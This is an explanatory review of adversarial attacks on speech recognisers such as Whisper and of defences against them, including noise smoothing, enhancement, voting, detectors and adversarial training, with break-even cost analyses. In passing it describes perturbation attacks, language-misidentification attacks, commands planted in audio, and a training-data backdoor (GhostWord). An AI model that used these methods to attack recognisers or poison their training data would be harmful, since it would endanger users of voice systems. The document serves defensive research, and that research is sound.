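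Language detection gives multilingual recognisers another weak point, which DeepSpeech 2 lacked. If the user doesn't specify a language, Whisper first guesses it from the audio. Olivier and Raj made Whisper medium guess wrongly with perturbations at 45 dB, and the WER rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian. A single perturbation that could be added to any recording raised the WER by 20 to 40 points in all seven languages they tested.

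A service that knows its users' language can avoid this attack by setting the language itself. For other services, smoothing might work better on the language guess than on the transcript. The number of languages is limited, so a vote over noisy passes can decide the label, as Cohen and colleagues intended for images. Olivier and Raj did not try this.

### Enhancement before medical transcription

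The 2021 off-the-shelf defence also filters the noisy audio. On DeepSpeech 2, the ASNR filter cut the clean WER sharply, but that recogniser had been trained only on clean speech. *When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether enhancement helps recognisers trained on noisy recordings.

The researchers work for EkaCare, an Indian company whose software writes notes from medical consultations. Most of its customers record on single-microphone devices, and the operating system often suppresses noise before the recogniser receives the audio. The researchers wanted to know whether this processing helps. An attacked recording may also pass through it, so a developer who measures a defence on clean audio files could get a different clean WER from the one users experience.

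The test material was 500 mock consultations, mostly in Indian English, which employees acted out and professionals transcribed. Chondhekar and colleagues added three kinds of noise at three levels each:

- continuous hospital sounds, such as ventilation and distant conversation, at SNRs of 50, 30 and 10 dB
- short bursts, such as beeps and slamming doors, at the same SNRs
- Gaussian noise at amplitudes of 0.001, 0.009 and 0.017

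Four recognisers transcribed every version with and without enhancement: Whisper large-v3, Nvidia's Parakeet, Gemini Flash 2.0 (an older Google model that handles audio as well as text) and EkaCare's own Parrotlet-a. The score was a "semantic" WER, which doesn't count harmless differences such as "5mg" for "five milligrams".

The enhancer was MetricGAN+, a neural network trained to improve automatic scores of how good speech sounds to people. Like the ASNR filter, it applies a gain to each frequency, but it learned from examples how to choose the gains.

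Enhancement increased the error rate by 1.1 to 46.6 points (median 3.3) in all 40 comparisons, including those on the original recordings without added noise. The table gives the semantic WER before and after enhancement at the loudest level of each kind of noise.

| Recogniser | Hospital sounds, 10 dB (%) | Short bursts, 10 dB (%) | Gaussian, 0.017 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.8 → 25.8 | 8.0 → 17.7 | 16.2 → 51.1 |
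| Parakeet | 10.9 → 16.8 | 10.1 → 13.3 | 15.6 → 27.5 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 7.3 → 12.3 | 6.4 → 9.5 | 11.2 → 57.8 |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2 → 9.2 | 3.5 → 6.9 | 7.7 → 22.5 |

The result is consistent across the forty comparisons, but they are not independent, because they all use the same enhancer and the same 500 recordings. EkaCare also has an interest in the ranking of the recognisers, because its own product, Parrotlet-a, came first. That interest matters less for the effect of enhancement, which made Parrotlet-a worse too.

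### How this noise compares with the 2021 defence

The Gaussian column is almost an unintended test of the off-the-shelf defence on current recognisers, with one noisy pass and no vote. How close it comes depends on the meaning of "amplitude", which Chondhekar and colleagues don't define. They added the noise with the Audiomentations library, whose example sets a minimum amplitude of 0.001 and a maximum of 0.015.

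Data-Juicer, a tool for preparing training data, has a function with the same setting names and the same two values. Its documentation page, *data_juicer.ops.mapper.audio_add_gaussian_noise_mapper module*, describes amplitude as a linear "noise amplification factor". Such a factor would multiply Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, so amplitude would equal sigma. This is an inference from a related tool, but it is the most natural interpretation.

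On that interpretation, 0.009 is just below the 2021 defence's lower sigma and 0.017 is just below its higher one. The SNRs might still differ, because they also depend on how loud the medical recordings were, which nobody reports.

Enhancement with MetricGAN+ more than tripled Whisper's WER, whereas Olivier and Raj found in 2021 that the ASNR filter nearly halved their Transformer's WER at a similar noise level.

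But the two experiments differ in the enhancer as well as the recogniser, so they can't show whether the ASNR filter would hurt Whisper. Gaussian noise suits the filter, but it seems to have been the hardest kind for MetricGAN+. At an average speech amplitude of 0.05, Gaussian noise of 0.017 gives an SNR of about 9 dB, close to the 10 dB of the loudest hospital sounds. Yet Gemini did 47 points worse with enhancement when the noise was Gaussian, and only 5 points worse when it was hospital sounds.

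SEGAN probably did poorly in 2021 because its training data had no Gaussian noise, and the same may be true of MetricGAN+. A fair test would be to run the ASNR filter on the medical recordings, which Chondhekar and colleagues have published with their code.

The figures without enhancement are more directly useful, because they show how much the defender's noise alone would raise the error rate. Whisper's error rate was about 6.5% on the original recordings and 16.2% with Gaussian noise of 0.017. With the same noise, Parrotlet-a's error rate was only 7.7%. A developer who wants to add noise as a defence can therefore avoid many of the added errors by choosing the right recogniser.

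### A general separation model before Whisper

MetricGAN+ dates from 2021, so a newer and larger model might do less damage. In *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026) tested SAM-Audio, a large model from Meta that uses a text description to extract a sound from a mixture. They prompted its smallest version to extract speech and transcribed the output with five sizes of Whisper.

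The Bengali recordings were 929 clips from travel videos on YouTube, with traffic, music and people talking while they ate. The English ones were 824 recordings from a Microsoft collection that mixes clean speech with everyday noise. The WER increased for every size of Whisper in both languages. But in six of the ten comparisons it was already between 110% and 127% before SAM-Audio processed the audio. Those transcripts were useless to begin with, so a further rise means little. Four comparisons remain:

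| Whisper version and language | WER on noisy audio (%) | WER after SAM-Audio (%) |
|---|---|---|
| tiny, English | 16.1 | 26.6 |
| base, English | 10.5 | 21.7 |
| medium, English | 18.7 | 27.4 |
| large-v3, Bengali | 65.8 | 77.4 |

Something may have gone wrong in the English tests. Whisper large-v3, normally among the most accurate versions, had a WER of 119% on recordings that Whisper base transcribed with a WER of 10.5%. It also took more than six times the recordings' duration to process them, but less than half the clips' duration for Bengali. Long stretches of repeated or invented text would explain both the errors and the delay. Islam and colleagues describe the larger versions as unstable in this test but don't investigate why.

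The most informative result concerns the quality of the audio. For the English recordings, clean originals were available, and Islam and colleagues measured how far the noisy and the processed versions deviated from them. They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\text{peak level}}{\sqrt{\text{mean squared difference from the clean audio}}}$$

SAM-Audio raised the average PSNR from 32.28 to 35.99 dB, which means the processed audio differed from the clean speech by about a third less. PSNR improved for 72% of the recordings, but Whisper base made twice as many errors on the processed audio. PSNR depends mostly on the loud parts of a recording, so a model can raise it by cleaning up the vowels even if it erases a faint "t" or "f" that distinguishes two words.

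Islam and colleagues also argue that the harm was widespread and did not come from a few difficult clips. Their evidence is a running average of the WER, with the recordings sorted by the WER each had before processing. This is weaker than it looks, because transcripts that were already perfect could get worse but not better. A count of how many transcripts improved and how many got worse would be more convincing.

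### Why cleaner audio can give worse transcripts

Chondhekar and colleagues offer two explanations, and Islam and colleagues discuss similar ones. One is that current recognisers have learned to handle noise, so enhancement helps little and may remove details the recogniser would have used. The other is that enhancement leaves artefacts, such as smeared frequencies or abrupt transitions, that listeners may not notice but that were absent from the recogniser's training data.

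There is good evidence that recognisers have learned to tolerate noise. Whisper small was much less affected by white noise than the SpeechBrain model of similar size. In the medical tests, faint noise even slightly improved some recognisers' results. But the amount of training data doesn't predict this tolerance well. Parakeet was trained on roughly a tenth as much speech as Whisper, yet the Gaussian noise reduced its accuracy less.

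Tolerance of noise can explain why enhancement doesn't help, but it can't on its own explain why enhancement makes recognition worse. When Chondhekar and colleagues enhanced the original recordings, which had no added noise, error rates rose by 1.3 to 3.2 points. There was little noise to remove, so the enhancer must have damaged the speech. With Gaussian noise of 0.017, the noise raised Whisper's error rate by about 10 points, and enhancement raised it by another 35.

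Enhancement can harm recognition by adding unfamiliar sounds or by deleting information. Retraining should correct the first problem but not the second. Both problems seem to occur. DeepSpeech 2 recovered almost fully when retrained on the output of Żelasko and colleagues' vocoder, but it still performed slightly worse with the ASNR filter, even after retraining.

The decoder, the part of the recogniser that produces the text, also seems to matter. Parrotlet-a has the same encoder as Whisper large-v3 but a different decoder, and its developers trained it for medical English. In the Gaussian test, enhancement made its results 15 points worse, compared with 35 points for Whisper. Either the different decoder or the medical training could explain the gap.

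Neither team examined which speech sounds the enhancers had changed. Islam and colleagues say that their experiments do not establish the cause, and Chondhekar and colleagues leave analysing the failures to later work.

### Where enhancement still helps

Enhancement helps more when the recogniser's training has not prepared it for the audio. Chondhekar and colleagues trace the practice of cleaning audio before recognition to older recognisers, which were trained only on clean speech and benefited greatly from enhancement. DeepSpeech 2 is a newer design but was also trained only on clean speech, which is consistent with its large gain from the ASNR filter.

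Whisper can also lack training on the kind of speech it has to recognise. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tests it on speakers whose illness or injury makes it hard to control the muscles used for speaking. Enhancement helped Whisper recognise words from these speakers before it was fine-tuned on such speech. Fine-tuning helped far more, and afterwards enhancement generally brought no further improvement, even when the fine-tuning used enhanced recordings. Similarly, the filter in the 2021 defence was useful only until the recogniser had been trained on noise.

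On one of the two datasets, however, fine-tuning made Whisper substantially worse at transcribing typical speakers, even though the training data included recordings of such speakers. A developer who fine-tunes Whisper on Gaussian noise should therefore check its accuracy on ordinary speech with and without the noise.

Whether enhancement helps current recognisers in very loud noise is less certain. Chondhekar and colleagues point out that their result may not hold below 0 dB, where the noise is stronger than the speech. Nothing in their data suggests that a reversal is near. With hospital sounds, the harm from enhancement for Whisper grew from 3 points at 50 dB to 17 points at 10 dB. Islam and colleagues cite earlier work in which a denoiser cut the WER on CHiME-4, a benchmark of noisy speech, by a relative 30% or more. They also cite a network for removing echoes, with reductions of up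 to 57% compared with older signal processing. Those systems removed different kinds of interference and fed different recognisers, so the gains may not apply to Whisper.

Training the enhancer together with the recogniser is probably the most promising approach, because the enhancer then learns to preserve the features the recogniser uses. Both teams recommend it for future work. Joshi and colleagues' denoiser, which learned from the recogniser's errors, reduced accuracy on ordinary speech only slightly. However, they used an older type of recogniser, and the method requires access to the recogniser's gradients, which outside developers don't have for a commercial model like Gemini.

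Processing that slightly harms recognition of ordinary speech may still help a recogniser under attack. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tests AudioPure, the diffusion-based purifier, in front of Whisper-small. AudioPure raised the clean WER on LibriSpeech from 4.75% to 6.17% but lowered the WER under PGD from 61.06% to 8.38%. The attacker had computed the perturbations for Whisper-small alone, so the 8.38% figure applies only to attackers who don't know about AudioPure.

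### The missing test of the complete defence

No published study from 2024 to 2026 seems to have tested added noise, enhancement and ROVER together on a current recogniser under attack. The 2022 experiment tested Whisper under attack with added noise but no enhancement, and its description mentions no vote. The medical study combined noise with enhancement, but on recordings that had not been attacked. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* mentions the 2021 defence as earlier work but does not include it among the eight defences it compares. One of the eight is a vote over different numerical precisions, which left the WER of Whisper-small under PGD at 45.62%. That vote adds no noise, so the result gives little indication of how ROVER would perform on noisy passes.

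From the evidence so far, a version without the filter looks like the best starting point for a recogniser such as Whisper. In the 2021 defence, training on noise made the filter unnecessary, and Whisper's tolerance of noise takes the place of that training. A vote might also remove Whisper's hallucinated text, if it differs from one noisy pass to the next.

The extra passes would be slow with a large model. In Islam and colleagues' tests, Whisper base took about 8% of a recording's length to transcribe it, and large-v3 took 44% on the Bengali clips. Sixteen passes in sequence would take about 1.3 times the length of the audio with base and seven times with large-v3.

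A retest would need to measure WER on clean speech and under an adaptive attack, for one noisy pass and for a vote over sixteen, each with and without the ASNR filter. It should also include a targeted attack, for which Olivier and Raj published their code in 2022. Whisper base would be a sensible first choice, because running it sixteen times takes little compute and results for a smoothed version already exist.

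## When the loss on ordinary speech is worth accepting

Testing a defence shows how many errors it adds on ordinary speech and how many it prevents under attack. Whether to use it also depends on how common attacks are, how much harm they do, and who the extra errors affect.

### The break-even share of attacks

Suppose attackers have altered a share q of all recordings. Let C be the rise in clean WER when the defence is on, and A the fall in WER on attacked recordings. If both kinds of recording are about equally long, the defence adds (1 − q)C errors per hundred words and prevents qA. It lowers the average WER when

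$$qA > (1-q)\,C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{C}{C+A}$$

The numbers for DeepSpeech 2 come from Olivier and Raj's tests of the separate components. Without a defence, its WER was 8% on ordinary speech and 100% under PGD at 25 dB. With the trained defence at the lower sigma, its WER was 9% on ordinary speech and 59% under the attack, so C is 1 and A is 41. The break-even share is therefore 1/42, or 2.4%. The last column gives the break-even share for the same design with a single noisy pass and no vote.

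| Design | Clean WER (%) | WER under PGD, 25 dB (%) | Break-even share (%) | Break-even without ROVER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, σ = 0.01 | 9 | 59 | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| Trained, σ = 0.02 | 14 | 60 | 13 | 23 |
| Off-the-shelf, σ = 0.01 | 20 | 60 | 23 | 27 |
| Off-the-shelf, σ = 0.02 | 36 | 56 | 39 | 46 |

ROVER lowers the break-even share in every row, mainly because it lowers WER on clean speech. MP3 compression, which needs only one pass, breaks even at 4.5%.

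The 2.4% break-even share is imprecise because the published WERs are rounded to whole numbers, so the true value of C could be anywhere between almost zero and almost two points. Olivier and Raj elsewhere give a clean WER of 11% for the same design, which would raise the break-even share to 6.8%.

Doubling sigma is not worthwhile for the trained version under PGD. At 20 dB, the only noise limit where it helped, it lowers the error rate by four points under attack but raises it by five on ordinary speech, so it would reduce errors overall only if attackers had altered more than 5/9, or 56%, of the recordings. The reason to use the higher sigma is CW, which then has to be 6 dB louder.

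For Whisper base under PGD at 35 dB, Olivier and Raj's 2022 figures give a break-even share of about 10% at σ = 0.02 and 23% at σ = 0.03.

No transcription service seems to publish how often it is attacked this way. Even a 1% attack rate seems high for dictation or captions, because few people have a reason to sabotage the recordings. By average WER alone, none of the four designs would be worth running for these uses.

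### What the average leaves out

Average WER counts every wrong word equally, but one planted command can do more harm than many misheard words. Suppose requests to a voice assistant are ten words long, and a command that unlocks a door does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary errors. The trained defence at the lower sigma adds about 0.1 errors per request. CW attacks can still succeed, but only with audible noise. If that noise deters or exposes half the attackers, the defence prevents harm equal to 500 ordinary errors per attempt, and the break-even share of requests that are attacks falls to 0.1/500.1, or about one in 5,000.

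The higher sigma adds another 0.5 errors per request. To justify those errors, it would have to stop all the remaining attackers if one request in 1,000 is an attack, but only another 5% of attackers if one in 100 is.

The formula can also overstate a defence's value, because it counts improvements that still leave the transcript unusable. At 25 dB, all four designs still get more than half the words wrong. If users consider such a transcript worthless, no attack rate justifies using any of these designs against that attack. At 35 dB, the WER falls from 63% to between 31% and 40%, which may be enough to show what a recording is about.

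Attackers also choose their targets, so the overall share of attacked recordings can be misleading. Olivier and Raj point out that someone could use an untargeted attack to get hate speech past an automatic filter. Suppose a platform receives a million recordings, 1,000 of them contain hate speech, and half of those 1,000 have been altered by an attack. Attacked recordings then make up 0.05% of the total, far below every value in the table, but 50% of the recordings the filter is supposed to catch.

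Such an uploader may not mind audible noise, either. At 15 dB the trained defence has a WER of 100%, the same as with no defence, so A is zero.

### Who bears the loss

A rise of one point in average WER could mean one more error per hundred words for everyone, or ten more for a tenth of the speakers. If a defence raises a group's WER by ten points on ordinary speech and lowers it by 40 under attack, it breaks even for that group when attacks make up 20% of the input, even if the break-even share for all speakers is close to 2.4%.

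Nobody seems to have measured the 2021 defence separately for different accents or recording conditions. Since sigma is fixed, people who speak softly or sit far from the microphone probably lose more accuracy.

There is slightly more evidence about enhancement. Chondhekar and colleagues found enhancement raised error rates on medical speech in Indian English, but they had no other accent to compare and say their result needs checking on others. They also cite earlier work on DENOASR, which found that denoising can introduce or amplify demographic bias in speech recognition. In medicine, a wrong word may be a drug or a dose, so even a small rise in WER could matter.

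*Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026) shows how an average can mislead. It tests three enhancement models on speech recorded inside MRI scanners, using five collections of recordings and three recognisers. The baseline was audio that had already gone through conventional signal processing. PASE lowered WER by 1.03 points on average because of a few large improvements, but it raised WER in nine of the fifteen comparisons and lowered it in only five. RE-USE lowered WER in eleven comparisons, and the third model raised it in thirteen.

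Nafez and colleagues' defence, which fine-tunes a recogniser on attacked recordings, raised clean WER by 2.5 points on average. The rise ranged from 0.1 points for one Whisper model in Portuguese to 4.6 points for a wav2vec 2.0 model in Polish. It was not clearly larger for languages with little training data. WER rose by 1.8 points in Finnish and 1.4 in Vietnamese, which each had less than three hours of original training speech. These figures compare whole languages, so they would not show a loss concentrated on some speakers.

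### Whether the trade-off is necessary

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness exists even in a simple, constructed example.

Suppose a recogniser has to decide between "on" and "off". One strong cue gives the right answer in 95% of recordings, and no quiet perturbation can change it. The other 100 cues are faint. Each averages +0.3 for "on" and −0.3 for "off", and they vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A single faint cue is right only 62% of the time, but the sum of all 100 has a mean of 30 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 10, so it is right 99.9% of the time.

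An attacker who can shift each faint cue by 0.6 moves the average from +0.3 to −0.3, and the sum then gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time. A recogniser that does not use the faint cues is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, but when there is no attack it is almost five points less accurate than one that uses them. More training data would not remove this conflict, because the faint cues do carry information.

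How far this applies to speech depends on how much information the strong cues contain. People usually understand a quietly attacked recording as well as the original, so enough cues must survive the attack for accurate transcription. This suggests that any unavoidable loss is small, at least for perturbations too quiet to affect a listener. Tsipras and colleagues also argue that robust classifiers learn features that differ from those of ordinary classifiers and tend to match human perception better.

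*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) divides a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

The natural error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share it gets right but which lie so close to the decision boundary that a permitted perturbation can change the answer. The paper's training method, TRADES, reduces both together. It is usually written as

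$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers. In the second, D measures how much the output changes under the worst perturbation, and the weight β sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy.

Separating the error on clean speech from the error added by an attack helps in comparing defences, though it does not prove that reducing one must increase the other. At 25 dB, PGD adds only 20 points to the WER of the off-the-shelf version at the higher sigma, compared with 50 for the trained version at the lower sigma. But the off-the-shelf version starts from a clean WER of 36%, so the two have almost equal WERs under attack.

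There is some evidence from image recognition that more accurate models are easier to fool. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 image classifiers. According to one of its fitted curves, the perturbation an attacker needs at 80% accuracy is about a third as large as at 60%. The paper's explanation is that a model that can distinguish similar dog breeds has to be sensitive to small differences, which an attacker can imitate.

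In the Whisper family, larger size came with better results on both clean and attacked speech. From the smallest multilingual model to the largest, clean WER fell from 5.8% to 1.6%, and WER under PGD at 35 dB fell from 103% to 45.3%. A developer can therefore sometimes improve both results at once. However, the larger size may account for both gains, so there may still be a trade-off among models of equal size.

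Better training can also reduce the loss. Nafez and colleagues compared their method with standard adversarial fine-tuning, which trains on attacks against the current version of the model. In four tests where the attacker had full access to the defended recogniser, the two methods' WERs under attack were within 0.6 points of each other, but the new method's clean WER was 0.5 to 2.5 points lower. Doubling the length of the standard method's training also slightly improved WER, both on clean speech and under attack. For one Whisper model in Polish, clean WER fell from 12.9% to 12.5% and WER under transferred attacks fell from 44.0% to 41.5%.

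Extra training data doesn't always need transcripts. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) cites the argument that robustness means stability around natural inputs, and that learning it shouldn't inherently require labels. For example, the second term of the TRADES loss doesn't use the correct label y. Untranscribed speech is plentiful, so this could matter for speech recognisers.

Nafez and colleagues' training includes a similar method, which penalises the distance between the recogniser's internal representation of an attacked recording and the public model's representation of the original, without using the transcript. For Whisper medium, adding this penalty lowered clean WER by 0.8 points in each of three languages and WER under transferred attacks by 4.2 to 4.7 points. For wav2vec 2.0, it lowered WER under these attacks by about two points but raised clean WER by about half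 a point.

Other speech experiments show a much worse trade-off. In *GhostWord*, Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors, which an attacker plants by adding altered recordings to the training data. A faint sound lasting about 0.4 seconds then makes the recogniser write a word the attacker chose. Four methods of repairing the recogniser reduced the attack's average success rate from 89.3% to 29.1%, but raised clean WER from 21.5% to 45.0%. They suggest this happens because a recogniser chooses among tens of thousands of text pieces, so suppressing the planted word spreads its probability over many wrong alternatives.

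That analysis describes a tendency in recognisers that already contain a backdoor, so it does not show that resisting perturbations requires some minimum loss of accuracy on ordinary speech. The loss varies so much between methods that current defences probably reduce accuracy more than they have to.

### Running the defence only after an alarm

The simplest ways to reduce the 2021 defence's loss on ordinary speech are noise training and a smaller sigma. Together they lower the break-even share at 25 dB from 39% to 2.4%. A developer could reduce the loss further by running the defence only on recordings that a detector flags.

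If the detector flags a share a of ordinary recordings and a share d of attacked ones, the condition becomes

$$q > \frac{aC}{aC+dA}$$

In a set of 10,000 recordings of twenty words each, ten of them attacked, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 1% would catch nine attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. The table gives the expected number of wrong words, using the WERs for PGD at 25 dB.

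| Design | When it runs | Errors added | Errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, σ = 0.01 | Always | 1,998 | 82 |
| Trained, σ = 0.01 | After an alarm | 20 | 74 |
| Off-the-shelf, σ = 0.02 | Always | 55,944 | 88 |
| Off-the-shelf, σ = 0.02 | After an alarm | 559 | 79 |

With the detector, the trained defence prevents more errors than it adds even when only one recording in 1,000 (0.1%) is attacked, because its break-even share of attacked recordings falls to about 0.03%. The off-the-shelf version still adds more errors than it prevents, because its break-even share is 0.7%.

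The false-alarm rate determines whether the loss on ordinary speech is worth accepting. At 20%, roughly the rate of Kühne and colleagues' diffusion-based detector, the trained defence would add about 400 errors, more than five times as many as it would prevent.

False alarms probably also affect some speakers more than others, because a detector based on disagreement between transcripts is most likely to flag speech that is hard to recognise, such as noisy or heavily accented recordings. If the defence raises the error rate on those recordings by ten points instead of one, it adds 200 errors and again does more harm than good. The detector would then reduce the total number of added errors but concentrate them among people who already get the worst transcripts.

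Attackers can also try to avoid triggering the alarm. If only 10% of attacks trigger it, the trained defence prevents about eight errors and adds twenty. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, describe a possible remedy from image classification called ACES, in which a learned selector chooses between the smoothed and the ordinary model for each input. Smoothing can protect the selector too, but this requires more noisy passes. Nobody seems to have tried ACES for transcription.

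In the 2021 tests, the noise-trained recogniser had a WER of 12% on ordinary speech without added noise, compared with 8% for the original. A developer would therefore have to keep the original recogniser for recordings that raise no alarm, and hold both models in memory.

A voice assistant could transcribe each request normally and run the defence only if the transcript contains a sensitive command, such as making a payment or unlocking a door. If the defended transcript contains the same command, the assistant would carry it out. Otherwise, it would ask the user to confirm. An attacker would then have to fool both the ordinary and the defended recogniser with the same recording. This wouldn't help against attacks that ruin the transcript, but it would limit the defence's extra errors to the few requests that trigger it.

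### The price of sixteen passes

Running the sixteen copies in one batch saves time only if the graphics card would otherwise be partly idle. A busy service already fills its batches with different users' recordings, so it would need close to sixteen times as much hardware.

Using the defence selectively avoids most of this extra computation. Pizarro and colleagues' detector transcribes every recording three times. At the alarm rates in the example, running the sixteen passes only on flagged recordings would bring the average to about 3.2 passes per recording. Checking only sensitive commands would lower the average further, to 1.3 passes if one request in fifty is sensitive.

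Training a more robust recogniser takes extra time once, but transcription afterwards takes no longer than before. On about 30 hours of Polish speech, one pass through the training data took Nafez and colleagues 0.42 hours with ordinary fine-tuning of Whisper medium and 5.20 hours with their defence. Four passes would take about 21 hours instead of less than two. The break-even share, averaged over three languages and four models, was 3.7%, but this figure applies only to attackers who compute perturbations on the public model.

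A developer could also use the extra computation to run a larger recogniser. Whisper large has about 21 times as many parameters as Whisper base. Based on Olivier and Raj's 2022 figures for PGD at 35 dB, the undefended large model would have a lower average WER than Whisper base with added noise at σ = 0.02 unless attackers had altered more than about 45% of the recordings. Voting might narrow the gap, but the larger model would still make far fewer errors on ordinary speech.
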